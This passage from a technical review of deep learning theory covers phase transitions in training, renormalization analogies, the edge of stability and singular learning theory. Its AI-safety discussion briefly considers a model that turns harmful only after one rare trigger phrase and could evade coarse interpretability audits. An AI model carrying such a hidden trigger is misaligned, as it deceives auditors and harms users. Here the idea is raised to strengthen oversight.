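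Abbe and colleagues measure this difference with the leap of a target. They write the target as a sum of products and order the products so that the largest number of new variables introduced by any one product is as small as possible. That number is the leap. For ±1 inputs, the staircase above has a leap of 1 and the parity a leap of 4. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a target with leap L should take about d^(L−1) training steps, or about d steps if L is 1. For d = 100 inputs, that is on the order of a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the parity. A lazy network has fixed features, so it learns the staircase no more easily than the parity, and both require on the order of d⁴ examples or features.

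In one of their experiments, the target had four terms, with 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, so successive terms introduced 1, 4, 4 and 5 new ones. The error dropped in four stages separated by plateaus. The general law is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for one class of functions with Gaussian inputs, using networks with a single hidden layer and a modified training procedure. Their proof of the step-by-step pattern also requires the leaps to get larger as training goes on.

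Adding the product of the first k variables to a target made of 2k variables reduces the training time from about d^(2k−1) steps to about d^(k−1). This matters for forecasting because it means the time a network takes to learn a skill can depend on which simpler skills it learns first from the same data.

### The order of the transition under weight decay

Engineers often use weight decay, a penalty added to the loss in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which pulls every weight toward zero. Its strength γ can serve as a control parameter in place of time or data. In linear networks, the number of hidden layers determines whether the resulting transition is continuous or first-order.

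Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, derived the lowest point of the loss for linear networks of any depth with a single output. A stripped-down case, with one weight per layer and all weights equal to w, is enough to show why depth matters. With one hidden layer there are two weights, and the loss for a pattern of strength s is

(s − w²)² + 2γw² = s² + 2(γ − s)w² + w⁴

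If γ is larger than s, the lowest point is at w = 0 and the network has learned nothing. Once γ drops below s, the lowest point moves to w² = s − γ. The learned strength w² grows from zero without a jump, so the transition is continuous.

With two hidden layers there are three weights, and the loss becomes

(s − w³)² + 3γw² = s² + 3γw² − 2sw³ + w⁶

For small w, the w² term is much larger than the w³ term, so any amount of weight decay makes w = 0 a local minimum. A second minimum, away from zero, exists only if the weight decay is weak enough. For s = 1, it appears at γ ≈ 0.47 as γ decreases, and becomes the lower of the two at γ ≈ 0.40. There, the best value of the learned strength w³ jumps from 0 to 0.5, which makes the transition first-order.

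Ziyin and colleagues proved the general results behind this example. With one hidden layer, the all-zero solution is the best one exactly when the correlation between inputs and target is too weak compared with the weight decay. With two or more hidden layers, the all-zero solution is always a local minimum, and every other solution lies at least a certain distance away. Some common initialization methods can start a deep network so close to zero that it converges to this useless minimum. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) describes deeper linear networks with many patterns. As weight decay is reduced, the patterns become learnable one after another, from strongest to weakest, each through its own first-order transition.

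Ordinary nonlinear networks can show a similar sequence. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained networks with two hidden layers to recognize handwritten digits, then gradually raised the weight decay, retraining each time until the loss settled. They found five pronounced jumps in the error, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognize particular digits. Three networks started from different solutions gave indistinguishable curves. However, Ersoy and colleagues located the jumps by sweeping through values of the weight decay and did not calculate their positions from the data. The sweep also does not give the training step at which a normal run would learn each digit.

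### Grokking as a first-order transition

Researchers first noticed grokking in small networks trained on arithmetic. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) develops a theory of grokking for a student network with one hidden layer that learns from a teacher. The teacher's output depends on a single direction in the input. It consists of a linear part, which is easy to learn, and a smaller cubic part, which is hard. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between the weights of one hidden neuron and the teacher's direction.

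Training includes random noise and continues until the weights reach equilibrium. The probability of finding a neuron with overlap Φ with the teacher is then proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs and S is a function derived in the paper. Because d is large, nearly all neurons sit at the lowest points of S. At first the only such point is Φ = 0, and neurons fluctuate around it. As the amount of data increases or the noise decreases, two other minima, near Φ = +1 and Φ = −1, fall to the same level as the first. Neurons can then jump between minima.

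The transition depends on a single combination of quantities,

u = n²σₐ² / (σ⁴dN)

where n is the number of examples, N is the number of hidden neurons, σ² is the strength of the noise and σₐ² sets the size of the output weights. For the teacher in their experiments, the critical value is about 30.2. With 3,000 examples, 150 inputs, 700 neurons and σₐ² = 8/700, the formula puts the transition at σ² ≈ 0.18. In simulations of 200 networks, the student began to learn the cubic part at about that noise level, and the change became sharper as Rubin and colleagues scaled up the whole system. A network with fixed features would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part.

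Only some of the neurons jump at first. When they align with the teacher, the error shrinks, which weakens the pull on the rest. This produces a mixed phase, in which a fraction of the neurons have jumped and that fraction rises as conditions change. Rubin and colleagues compare it to droplets of water forming in a vapor. After a sudden start, the output of the whole network can therefore improve gradually, even though each neuron jumps. In a second model, based on addition with remainders, the calculated mixed phase runs from σ² ≈ 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by 30% over that range.

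This is only a partial theory of grokking. To make the equations solvable, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs. This removes the gap between performance on training examples and on new ones, which is the most recognizable feature of grokking, although their simulations with limited data do show the gap. The theory also describes equilibrium, with data, noise and width as its control parameters, so it does not give how many training steps a network takes to grok.

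### Attention by position and by meaning

A single attention layer is the closest of these models to a language model. It can select which tokens to combine by their position in the sentence or by their meaning. In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) calculated which method fits the training data best.

In this model, each sentence has two tokens, and each token is a random vector with d components. The teacher combines the tokens partly by content and partly by a fixed positional rule, and a number ω between 0 and 1 sets the share of the positional rule. The two order parameters are θ, the overlap between the student's weights and the teacher's content-based weights, and m, the overlap between the student's weights and the vectors that mark position. The control parameter is α = n/d, the number of training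 sentences per component.

When n and d are both very large, the equations have two relevant solutions: a positional one, in which m is above zero and θ is zero, and a semantic one, in which m is zero and θ is above zero. The positional solution has the lower training loss below a critical value of α, and the semantic solution has the lower loss above it. Both order parameters jump at the critical value, so the transition is first-order in the terms used here. The transition takes more data to reach when the teacher is more positional. Experiments with 1,000 components agreed well with the calculation.

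The change also affects performance. In the example that Cui and colleagues examine most closely, the attention layer did worse below the transition than a linear model that can use only position. It overtook the linear model only after semantic attention had become the better solution, and in some cases it needed still more data.

In these experiments, however, Cui and colleagues started training close to the solution they wanted to reach. For the semantic solution, this meant starting from the teacher's weights, which nobody training a real model would have. From random weights, training sometimes reached one solution, sometimes the other, and sometimes got stuck elsewhere. The calculation identifies the best solution for a given amount of data but does not show whether gradient descent will find it.

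### Calculating the jump requires knowing the target

The models differ in their control parameters, but a researcher who wants to calculate the transition always needs a description of the task.

| Model | Order parameter | Control parameter | What the researcher must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear network | Strength with which the network reproduces a pattern | Training time | The pattern's strength in the data, the starting weights and the learning rate |
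| Teacher and student with several hidden units | How unequally a student unit overlaps with the teacher units | Training time, or data at equilibrium | The teacher's design and, for the timing, the initial differences between units |
| Parity and staircase targets | Weight on the relevant inputs | Training time | The products that make up the target |
| Linear network with weight decay | Strength with which the network reproduces a pattern | Weight decay | The correlation between inputs and target, and the network's depth |
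| Grokking theory | Overlap of a neuron with the teacher's direction | Data, noise or width | The form of the teacher's function, including the size of its cubic part |
| Single attention layer | Overlaps with content-based weights and with position vectors | Training sentences per component | The teacher's attention rule and its mix of content and position |

This requirement is easy to meet in the linear network. A researcher can compute the strengths of the patterns directly from the correlations between inputs and outputs in the training data, without knowing what the patterns mean.

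For a parity target, extracting the information needed to forecast learning could take about as much computation as training the network. The label is the product of k of the n input bits, each written as +1 or −1. The product of any other set of bits has zero correlation with the label, so simple correlations don't reveal which bits matter. With k = 10 and n = 1,000, checking every possible set would take about 2.6 × 10²³ tests. If the labels contain no errors, there is an algebraic shortcut. But with even a little noise, as Barak and colleagues note, researchers believe that the computation must grow as a power of n that increases with k. The computation needed to train a network grows in much the same way.

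Researchers may be able to get some warning without knowing the target. Rubin and colleagues suggest looking for outliers in the distribution of weights or neuron activity, which might show that a network is close to grokking. The exponential growth during the plateaus of the other models also suggests that warning is possible, since something inside the network changes well before the loss does. But in the solved models, researchers knew which overlap to measure because they had written the teacher themselves. An unexplained outlier in a large network would indicate that a new feature was forming, but not which ability it would support or whether that ability was dangerous.

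Exact theory can predict a sudden jump in learning only when the researcher already knows what the network will learn. Even then, only models that follow training through time can predict when the jump will happen, and they also require the starting weights or at least their typical size.

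## Renormalization: averaging out detail across scales

A researcher has to know the task in detail to calculate a transition in the solvable models. Physicists can predict a good deal about how a real magnet behaves near its critical temperature without knowing every force between its atoms. They use renormalization, which averages out fine detail step by step and tracks how the description changes with scale. Most details become irrelevant at larger scales, and the few that remain control the large-scale behavior. If training worked like this, a researcher could predict some of what a large network will do without a complete description of its data.

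### One step on a chain of spins

Take a long chain of atoms, each pointing up (+1) or down (−1). Two neighbors have energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they point opposite ways. At temperature T, each neighboring pair s₁, s₂ contributes a factor e^(Ks₁s₂) to the probability of an arrangement, where K = J/T is the coupling.

Now remove every second atom by averaging over what it might be doing. For three atoms in a row, this means adding up the factor e^(K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃)) for both directions of the middle atom. The sum is 2cosh(2K) if the outer atoms agree and 2 if they disagree, where cosh x is the average of e^x and e^(−x). The outer atoms are therefore cosh(2K) times as likely to agree as to disagree. Direct neighbors with coupling K′ would be e^(2K′) times as likely to agree, so the thinned-out chain behaves exactly like an ordinary chain with the coupling

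K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K)

Starting from K = 1, repeated steps reduce the coupling to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.013. The atoms that remain after four steps were originally 16 places apart and are almost independent. A coupling that stays the same from step to step is a fixed point. Hohm shows that the chain's only finite fixed point is K = 0, which is complete disorder. Every chain above absolute zero moves toward this point under repeated steps, so the chain has no phase transition.

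A square grid of atoms does have one. Removing half the atoms from the grid creates new couplings between atoms that were not neighbors before, and the next step creates still more. Hohm keeps only the coupling K between nearest neighbors and the coupling L between next-nearest neighbors, and approximates the step as

K′ = 2K² + L and L′ = K²

These equations have a second fixed point at K = 1/3, L = 1/9. Any small deviation from it is a mixture of two parts, one that grows by a factor of 1.72 at each step and one that shrinks to 0.39 of its size. After ten steps, the growing part is about 230 times its original size, and the shrinking part is less than a ten-thousandth of its original size. Physicists call the growing combination of couplings relevant and the shrinking one irrelevant. Temperature is relevant, so the magnet reaches the fixed point only at exactly the critical temperature.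 Hohm's rough calculation gives a critical temperature of 3J, and the exact value is 2.27J.

### What universality covers

Two magnets that differ only in irrelevant quantities approach the same fixed point and behave alike near their critical temperatures, which is called universality. Near the critical temperature T_c, the distance over which fluctuations spread grows like |1 − T/T_c|^(−ν). The exponent ν depends only on how fast the relevant deviation grows. Some liquids and magnets share the same exponents even though they are made of different parts.

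Simon and colleagues compare universality in physics with the tendency of differently designed networks to learn similar internal representations. If the comparison holds in detail, we could use measurements on a small network to predict how a transition develops in a frontier model. But in physics, universality covers the critical exponents and not the critical temperature, which depends on the strength of the forces and the arrangement of the atoms. A universal theory of training could therefore describe how warning signs build up before a transition without predicting the training step at which it happens. This kind of universality is also a property of continuous transitions, while several of the solvable models, including those of grokking and attention, have first-order transitions.

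### Layers as coarse-graining steps

Coarse-graining averages groups of variables into fewer, coarser ones. A deep network seems to do something similar when it turns pixels into edges and edges into objects. *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning* (Mehta and Schwab, 2014) made this idea precise for restricted Boltzmann machines, an early type of network that learns the statistics of unlabeled data. Such a machine has visible units, which hold the data, and hidden units. An energy E(v, h) determines the probability of each combination of visible values v and hidden values h. Training adjusts the energy until the visible units reproduce the statistics of the data. A second machine can then learn from the hidden units of the first, and so on.

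Kadanoff had developed a version of renormalization that also adds hidden spins. A function T(v, h) couples them to the original spins, and summing over the original spins leaves a coarser description in terms of the hidden ones. Mehta and Schwab showed that the two procedures correspond if

T(v, h) = −E(v, h) + H(v)

where H(v) is the energy function that describes the data. They then trained a stack of machines, with layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units, on simulated magnets of 40 by 40 atoms. Each hidden unit came to depend on a compact block of atoms, and the blocks grew from layer to layer. A penalty on the weights encouraged each unit to have few connections, but nothing in the design told the network which atoms were neighbors.

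Mehta and Schwab's "exact" correspondence does not guarantee that a network performs renormalization. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and Cheng, 2019) constructed examples that satisfy their equations without renormalizing. The paper also used temperature to compare trained machines with true renormalization. When a renormalization step halves the side of the grid, the temperature of the coarser magnet should roughly double. In simulations of true renormalization, it was about 2.3, 4.8 and 11 after successive steps. In a stack of three trained machines, the temperature jumped at first, then stayed fixed for two of the three inputs tested. For the third, hotter input, it fell between the second and third layers. The machines averaged over local regions, but their layers did not repeat the same renormalization step.

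Researchers have since extended the analogy to transformers. *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure* (2026) cites several papers that treat depth as the scale and attention as a way of pooling information from many tokens, with representations shifting from grammar toward meaning as depth increases. The description is suggestive, but physicists know which atoms to average in a magnet because they are neighbors, while words that belong together in a text may be far apart.

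*Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) applies coarse-graining to neurons in a network that groks. The method groups 500 neurons into 250 blocks, calculates two couplings before and after the grouping, and fits a linear map from the old pair to the new one. This map corresponds to the one that gave 1.72 and 0.39 for the square grid. But the fit is centered on the point where grokking occurs, which a researcher has to know already, so the method explains grokking after it happens and does not forecast it.

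### How signals change with depth

The mean-field equations for very wide networks resemble a renormalization calculation. Each layer is a step, q* is the fixed point, and χ determines whether small differences grow or shrink. At finite width, the signal strength also varies randomly from one network to another, and this variation accumulates with depth.

ReLU networks with a weight variance of 2 are simple enough to work out by hand. If a layer has signal strength q, doubling the squared output of one of its neurons gives a random number with mean q and variance 5q². The signal strength of the next layer is the average of N such numbers. Each layer therefore multiplies q by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/N. After L layers, the variance of q, as a fraction of its squared mean, is

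(1 + 5/N)^L − 1 ≈ 5L/N + ½(5L/N)² + …

The approximation holds when the width N is large, and it depends on the depth L and the width only through their ratio L/N. For 100 layers of width 10,000, the ratio is 0.01. The first term is then 0.05 and the second is 0.00125, so the first term is enough. The signal strength typically varies by about 23% from one random network to another, although a single layer adds only about 2%. A network with 10 layers of width 1,000 has the same ratio and nearly the same spread. With 100 layers of width 100, the ratio is 1 and the typical variation is about 11 times the mean, so the average no longer describes a typical network and the first few terms of the series are useless.

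Daniel Roberts, Sho Yaida and Boris Hanin developed this expansion into a general theory of deep networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2022). The leading term is the infinite-width limit. The first correction, proportional to L/N, includes a small amount of feature learning, because at this order the neural tangent kernel changes during training.

This use of renormalization has the best experimental support of any in deep learning. In experiments by Caesar and by Matveev and colleagues, departures from the infinite-width theory generally grew with the depth-to-width ratio. An engineer could use the ratio to judge how far a planned network will be from the lazy limit, but not to predict which abilities the network will learn or when.

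The connection to renormalization is partly a matter of terminology. The calculation sums over the activity of each layer in turn, much as the chain calculation sums over the middle atom. But deeper layers are not necessarily coarser, and the equations would be the same without the term "renormalization".

### Averaging out what the data cannot resolve

A third approach follows Kenneth Wilson, who averaged out a system's finest fluctuations one thin band at a time. In a very wide network, the kernel splits any function of the inputs into independent patterns, numbered by k, and gives each one an eigenvalue λₖ, which is larger for patterns that the network learns more easily. With P training examples and noise of variance σ², the network learns on average the fraction

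λₖ / (λₖ + σ²/P)

of pattern k. With 1,000 examples and σ² = 1, it learns about 91% of a pattern with eigenvalue 0.01 and about 9% of one with eigenvalue 0.0001.

*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson and colleagues, 2024) averages out the patterns that the network has too little data to learn. It starts with the smallest eigenvalues and stops at the first learnable pattern. In the simplest case, each removed pattern acts as extra noise on the rest and adds its eigenvalue to σ². Suppose the network in the example also has 5,000 unlearnable patterns, each with eigenvalue 0.0001. Removing them raises σ² from 1 to 1.5, so the network needs 50% more data to learn any remaining pattern equally well.

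Howard and colleagues tested the renormalized theory on a tiny problem. Their kernel could represent only a linear and a quadratic pattern, and the target, x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, has no overlap with either. Standard theory predicts that the network learns nothing on average, while the renormalized theory predicts a small linear response, with a slope of magnitude at most 0.03 in the main settings. Averages over many random datasets of 100 points showed the predicted trend. Howard and colleagues write that they know of no earlier work on renormalization and learning that calculated how well networks perform on new examples.

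This theory predicts that each pattern becomes learnable once P exceeds about σ²/λₖ. But the change is gradual. At a fixed noise level, the amount of data must grow 81-fold for the learned fraction of a pattern to rise from 10% to 90%. The theory also assumes a fixed kernel, so it doesn't cover abilities that depend on new features.

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, allow for slight departures from the infinite-width limit by adding a weak interaction, which can represent the effect of finite width or a change in the loss function. They rescale the system after each averaging step to distinguish relevant quantities from irrelevant ones. The interaction grows as the averaging moves toward the learnable patterns. With more data, more patterns are learnable, so the averaging stops earlier and the interaction grows less. Two networks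 that behave differently on a small dataset should therefore become more alike on a large one, as both approach the infinite-width limit. This is a form of universality, though it fails when too much of the target lies in patterns that are hard to learn.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues checked the theory by simulating noisy training on artificial data until it reached equilibrium. With 1,000 examples, the renormalized theory predicted the error on each pattern better than the infinite-width formula or a simple first-order correction did. They also calculated how to change the noise and the interaction so that a system with 500 examples would match one with 1,000 on the patterns they share, and the simulation confirmed the match. They checked their equations for how total loss falls with more data (a scaling law) only against a simplified version of the same theory.

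None of this yet describes sudden learning. The universality applies to networks that come to resemble the lazy limit, where no new features form. The equations of Peraza Coppola and colleagues also change with scale, so they have no ordinary fixed point like the one that marks the phase transition on the square grid.

### Proposals for AI safety

Researchers who study the internals of language models have to decide how finely to describe them. They could look for one feature that represents dishonesty, or for hundreds that represent particular kinds of false statement. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes using renormalization to find the appropriate scale. In physics, renormalization also shows which details have little effect on large-scale behavior. A similar result for neural networks could let an auditor examine a manageable number of coarse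 features and set an upper bound on the influence of everything else. Simon and colleagues argue for such a theory on the more general ground that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe.

The main objection is that nobody has identified the right coarse-graining for a language model. Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning has no precise definition of scale in data or models. In a magnet, scale is physical distance, and in a very wide network it can be defined by the eigenvalues of the network's kernel. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise, also have a natural scale, because adding noise to an image erases fine detail before the overall composition. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* acknowledges that language models are not explicitly trained to coarse-grain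 in this way, and that their internal hierarchy need not match the one given by kernel eigenvalues.

The proposal is to take the scale from the model itself. During training, a network groups information into structures that suit its design and data, and researchers should try to recover this grouping instead of imposing their own. Mehta and Schwab's experiment gives this some support, because their network grouped neighboring atoms into blocks without being given the atoms' positions. But physicists already knew the right coarse-graining for a magnet, so they could recognize it. For a language model, researchers would need an independent check, such as testing whether the coarse description correctly predicts the model's behavior on new kinds of input.

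Renormalization could also discard details that matter for safety. In renormalization, a detail is irrelevant if it has little effect on large-scale behavior, which usually means average behavior. A model that turns harmful only after one rare phrase could have almost the same average loss as a harmless model. A coarse description could match the average behavior of both models and still miss the difference between them, so a worst-case guarantee would need a coarse-graining that preserves rare but dangerous behavior.

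## Theory of the loss landscape: curvature, noise and degeneracy

Researchers can take any checkpoint of any network and measure how the loss changes as the parameters move away from it, without describing the task or choosing a scale. Theorists of the loss landscape try to predict from these measurements where training will go.

### Curvature in many directions

With one parameter, curvature is the second derivative of the loss. With d parameters, it takes a d × d table of second derivatives, the Hessian H. For a small move δ away from the parameters θ,

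L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H has d perpendicular eigenvectors, and the eigenvalue of each is the curvature of the loss along it. The loss curves upward along eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, downward along those with negative eigenvalues, and has no curvature along those with eigenvalue zero. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness.

Huang and Deng report that trained networks consistently have a few large eigenvalues and many near zero, and that training tends to move along the few sharp directions. Some of the flat directions come from symmetries. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the output unchanged.

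Early theories compared the loss to the energy of a spin glass. A point where the gradient is zero is a local minimum if every eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, and a saddle point if some are positive and others negative. If the signs were independent coin tosses, a network with 20 parameters would have all positive eigenvalues at about one in a million such points. The theories used a more careful version of this argument to conclude that poor local minima are exponentially rare in large networks, so saddle points are the main obstacle to training. Huang and Deng caution that nobody has verified the underlying assumptions, such as the independence of the variables, for practical networks.

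Later experiments found paths of almost constant loss between the solutions of separate training runs, which suggests that good solutions are not isolated valleys. When researchers first renumbered the hidden neurons of one network to match the other, even a straight path often had almost no barrier. But these experiments connected solutions to the same task with similar loss, so they do not rule out a barrier between a network that has an ability and one that lacks it. The deep linear networks with weight decay that Ziyin and colleagues analyzed have such a barrier, because the useless all-zero solution is always a local minimum.

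### The edge of stability

Curvature limits how long a training step can be. Along a direction with curvature a, the loss is ½ax², where x is the distance from the lowest point. The slope is ax, so a step of gradient descent gives

x(t+1) = x(t) − ηax(t) = (1 − ηa)x(t)

The distance shrinks only if 1 − ηa lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/η. At a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. With a curvature of 190, each step multiplies x by −0.9, so the parameter jumps back and forth across the valley but gets closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 210, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as large as at the start.

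In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the full dataset at every step and found that the sharpness rose until it reached this limit, 2/η. In one run, with a learning rate of 0.01 and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, the parameters began to oscillate along the sharpest direction when the sharpness reached 200. The loss spiked about 215 steps later. The loss still fell overall, with many short-lived rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit.

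Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern in many kinds of network, including a transformer. In another run, they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, and the sharpness immediately began to climb toward the new limit. Training with a learning rate small enough to avoid the limit altogether would be very slow. For one standard image network, they calculated that it would take at least 16,622 steps, while training at the edge took 329.

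Training does not diverge, because the curvature changes as the parameters move. Suppose the curvature S depends on a second parameter y, so that the loss is ½S(y)x². The slope in the y direction is ½S′(y)x², so gradient descent moves y toward lower curvature at a rate proportional to x². While the oscillation in x is small, this effect is negligible and the sharpness keeps rising. Once the oscillation is large, the effect brings the sharpness back below 2/η and the oscillation shrinks. The quadratic approximation misses this effect because it treats S as constant.

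Many exact theories of training do not describe the edge of stability. The equations for linear networks and for the lazy limit assume very small steps, and *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) points out that the sharpness then always stays below 2/η. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen and Damian (2024) instead average over the oscillations to derive an equation for the smoothed path, which closely predicted the long-term course of training in a variety of networks. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds an equation for the size of the oscillation. With this addition, the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, as it does in actual training, although the oscillations do not match exactly.

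When training uses random batches, the sharpness of the full loss usually settles below 2/η. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) found that batch sharpness settles at 2/η instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of each batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, averaged over batches. The experiments in *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) fit this finding only roughly. With a limit of 200 and batches of 100 examples, batch sharpness reached only about 183, while the full sharpness was about 200, compared with 208 for full-dataset training.

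Language models also train near the edge of stability for much of the time. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 787 million parameters. They froze training at a checkpoint, replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, and simulated further training at slightly different learning rates. In one example, after they corrected for directions of negative curvature, the simulation stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual learning rate and diverged at 1.2 times. Most checkpoints behaved similarly, but the effect disappeared at very small learning rates and small batch sizes. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) uses a measure that takes less compute and reports rising sharpness in a model with 7 billion parameters.

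The rule also depends on the optimizer, the method that turns gradients into parameter updates. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across directions. In plain gradient descent on a quadratic loss, a step at the stability limit leaves the loss unchanged, and the next step exactly reverses the previous one. In language models with up to 1 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a generalized sharpness still settled near 2/η, but steps that left the loss roughly unchanged were far from reversing one another.

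For full-dataset gradient descent, the edge of stability predicts that sharpness will settle at 2/η, which an engineer can calculate before the run. This makes sharpness a poor warning signal for new abilities, because at the edge it depends on the learning rate, not on what the network is learning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that an estimate of sharpness rose in saved checkpoints of language models when engineers lowered the learning rate late in pretraining. Such a change in the training schedule would set off an alarm based on sudden changes in sharpness. A spike in the loss could also be a false alarm, since oscillation alone can cause one.

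### Noise as temperature

The randomness of batches acts like a temperature, and a short calculation shows what sets its size. Suppose the gradients of individual examples have variance C. The average gradient over a batch of B examples has variance C/B, and the learning rate multiplies it, so each step adds a random displacement with variance η²C/B. If one unit of time is 1/η steps, the random displacements over that time add up to a variance of ηC/B. For small steps, training then approximately follows a Langevin equation, which physicists first used for a particle jostled by molecules:

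dθ = −∇L dt + √(ηC/B) dW

Here dW is the change in a pure random walk over a short time. The training settings affect the strength of the noise only through the effective temperature T = η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size. Doubling both leaves T unchanged, which explains the common rule of thumb of scaling them in proportion.

This formula is approximate. Many optimizers use momentum, in which each step keeps a fraction m of the previous one. Huang and Deng note that momentum multiplies the effective temperature by 1/(1 − m), or 10 for m = 0.9, and that the formula breaks down for large batches. C also varies with direction, since the noise tends to be strongest in the sharpest directions.

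If a network has to cross a barrier to reach a better solution, the temperature affects how long that takes. With uniform thermal noise, the average waiting time grows like e^(ΔL/T), where ΔL is the height of the barrier. If ΔL/T is 10, this factor is about 22,000. Halving the temperature raises it to 485 million, so a small error in the temperature or the barrier would make a forecast badly wrong. Huang and Deng describe a theoretical result by Mori and colleagues in which noise from random batches makes the waiting time less sensitive. It then depends on the barrier in the logarithm of the loss, and changes as a power of the learning rate instead of exponentially. A forecaster would still need to know the barrier to a solution the network has not yet found.

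In *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent*, Park, Lucini and Aarts (2025) mapped how training depends on temperature and on the variance of the initial weights. They trained only the weights between the student network's two hidden layers, which had 32 and 16 tanh neurons. For each combination of temperature and variance, they trained 100 students, each to imitate a different teacher.

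They found three phases, which they compare to those of a magnet with random interactions. At low temperature and small initial variance, the network learned the task. At high temperature, noise dominated and the weights kept growing. At low temperature and large initial variance, training was jammed because the outputs of most tanh neurons started near +1 or −1, where the activation function is almost flat and the gradient is tiny. Park and colleagues place the boundary of the jammed phase where the variance of the neurons' inputs is about 1/2. Above that value, the neurons' outputs cluster near ±1 instead of around zero.

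To find the boundary of the high-temperature phase, they followed the average gap S between the eigenvalues of the trained weight matrix multiplied by its transpose:

dS/dt = K + V·T/S + noise

Near a solution, K is negative and narrows the gap, while the term with T widens it. If the widening term stays larger, the network fails to converge. The calculated boundary matched the simulations well, but it uses the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio at the end of training, so it explains the outcome only after training. Park and colleagues also studied only one small network size. They suggest testing wider and deeper networks to see whether the boundaries become sharper, as they should at a real phase transition. They advise training at the highest temperature that is still in the learning phase.

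### Measuring degeneracy

The flat directions that sharpness leaves out could matter more for sudden learning, because they determine how many parameter settings achieve a given loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings that are near a solution and have a loss within ε of its loss. If all d eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, the loss is shaped like a bowl and V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the product of the eigenvalues. A single zero eigenvalue makes this formula infinite, and real networks have many eigenvalues at or near zero.

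Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces the formula with one that still works in such cases. As ε approaches zero, and apart from a possible logarithmic factor,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the exponent λ its name. For a bowl with d parameters, λ is d/2, so each parameter contributes one half. The paper compares two loss surfaces with two parameters each, w₁² + w₂², where λ is 1, and w₁²w₂⁴, where λ is 1/4. If the tolerance ε becomes 16 times smaller, the area of low loss shrinks to one sixteenth of its size on the first surface but only to one half on the second.

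In the two-weight linear network, the loss (s − w₁w₂)² depends only on the product of the weights. The settings with loss below ε form a strip along the curve w₁w₂ = s, with a width proportional to √ε. So λ is 1/2, and the two weights count as one parameter. Unlike sharpness, λ stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of variables, including the doubling and halving of weights in a ReLU network.

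### How more data changes the preferred solution

A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It gives every setting w a probability proportional to e^(−nL(w)), where n is the number of independent examples, multiplied by whatever probability the setting had before the data. Near a solution with loss L, most of the probability lies on settings whose loss is within about 1/n of L. Their volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so the total weight of the region is about e^(−nL)n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

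F ≈ nL + λ log n

The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms. The first term measures how badly the solution fits the data, and the second measures how complex it is. The fit term grows faster with n, so a Bayesian learner can prefer a simple, less accurate solution when data are scarce and switch to a complex, more accurate one as n grows.

Suppose the complex solution has a loss that is lower by 0.01 and a coefficient that is higher by 50. The free energies are equal when

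0.01n = 50 log n

which gives n ≈ 54,500. With 10,000 examples, the better fit is worth 100 and the extra complexity costs about 460, so the simple solution wins easily. With 100,000 examples, the better fit is worth 1,000 and the complexity costs about 576. The switch is sharp: 1% above the crossover, the odds in favor of the complex solution are already about 140 to one, and 5% above it they are about 60 billion to one. This is a first-order transition, since both solutions exist on either side of the crossover and only their probabilities change.

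The calculation is sensitive to the loss gap. If the gap were 0.009 instead of 0.01, the crossover would move to about 61,000 examples. More importantly, a forecaster would need to know the complex solution's loss and coefficient before the network had found that solution.

### Estimating the coefficient at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a realistic network, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Starting from a checkpoint w*, the computer takes many small gradient steps with added random noise, while a spring-like pull keeps the parameters close to w*. If the surrounding region is highly degenerate, the parameters can wander without raising the loss much. The estimate is

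λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during sampling − loss at w*)

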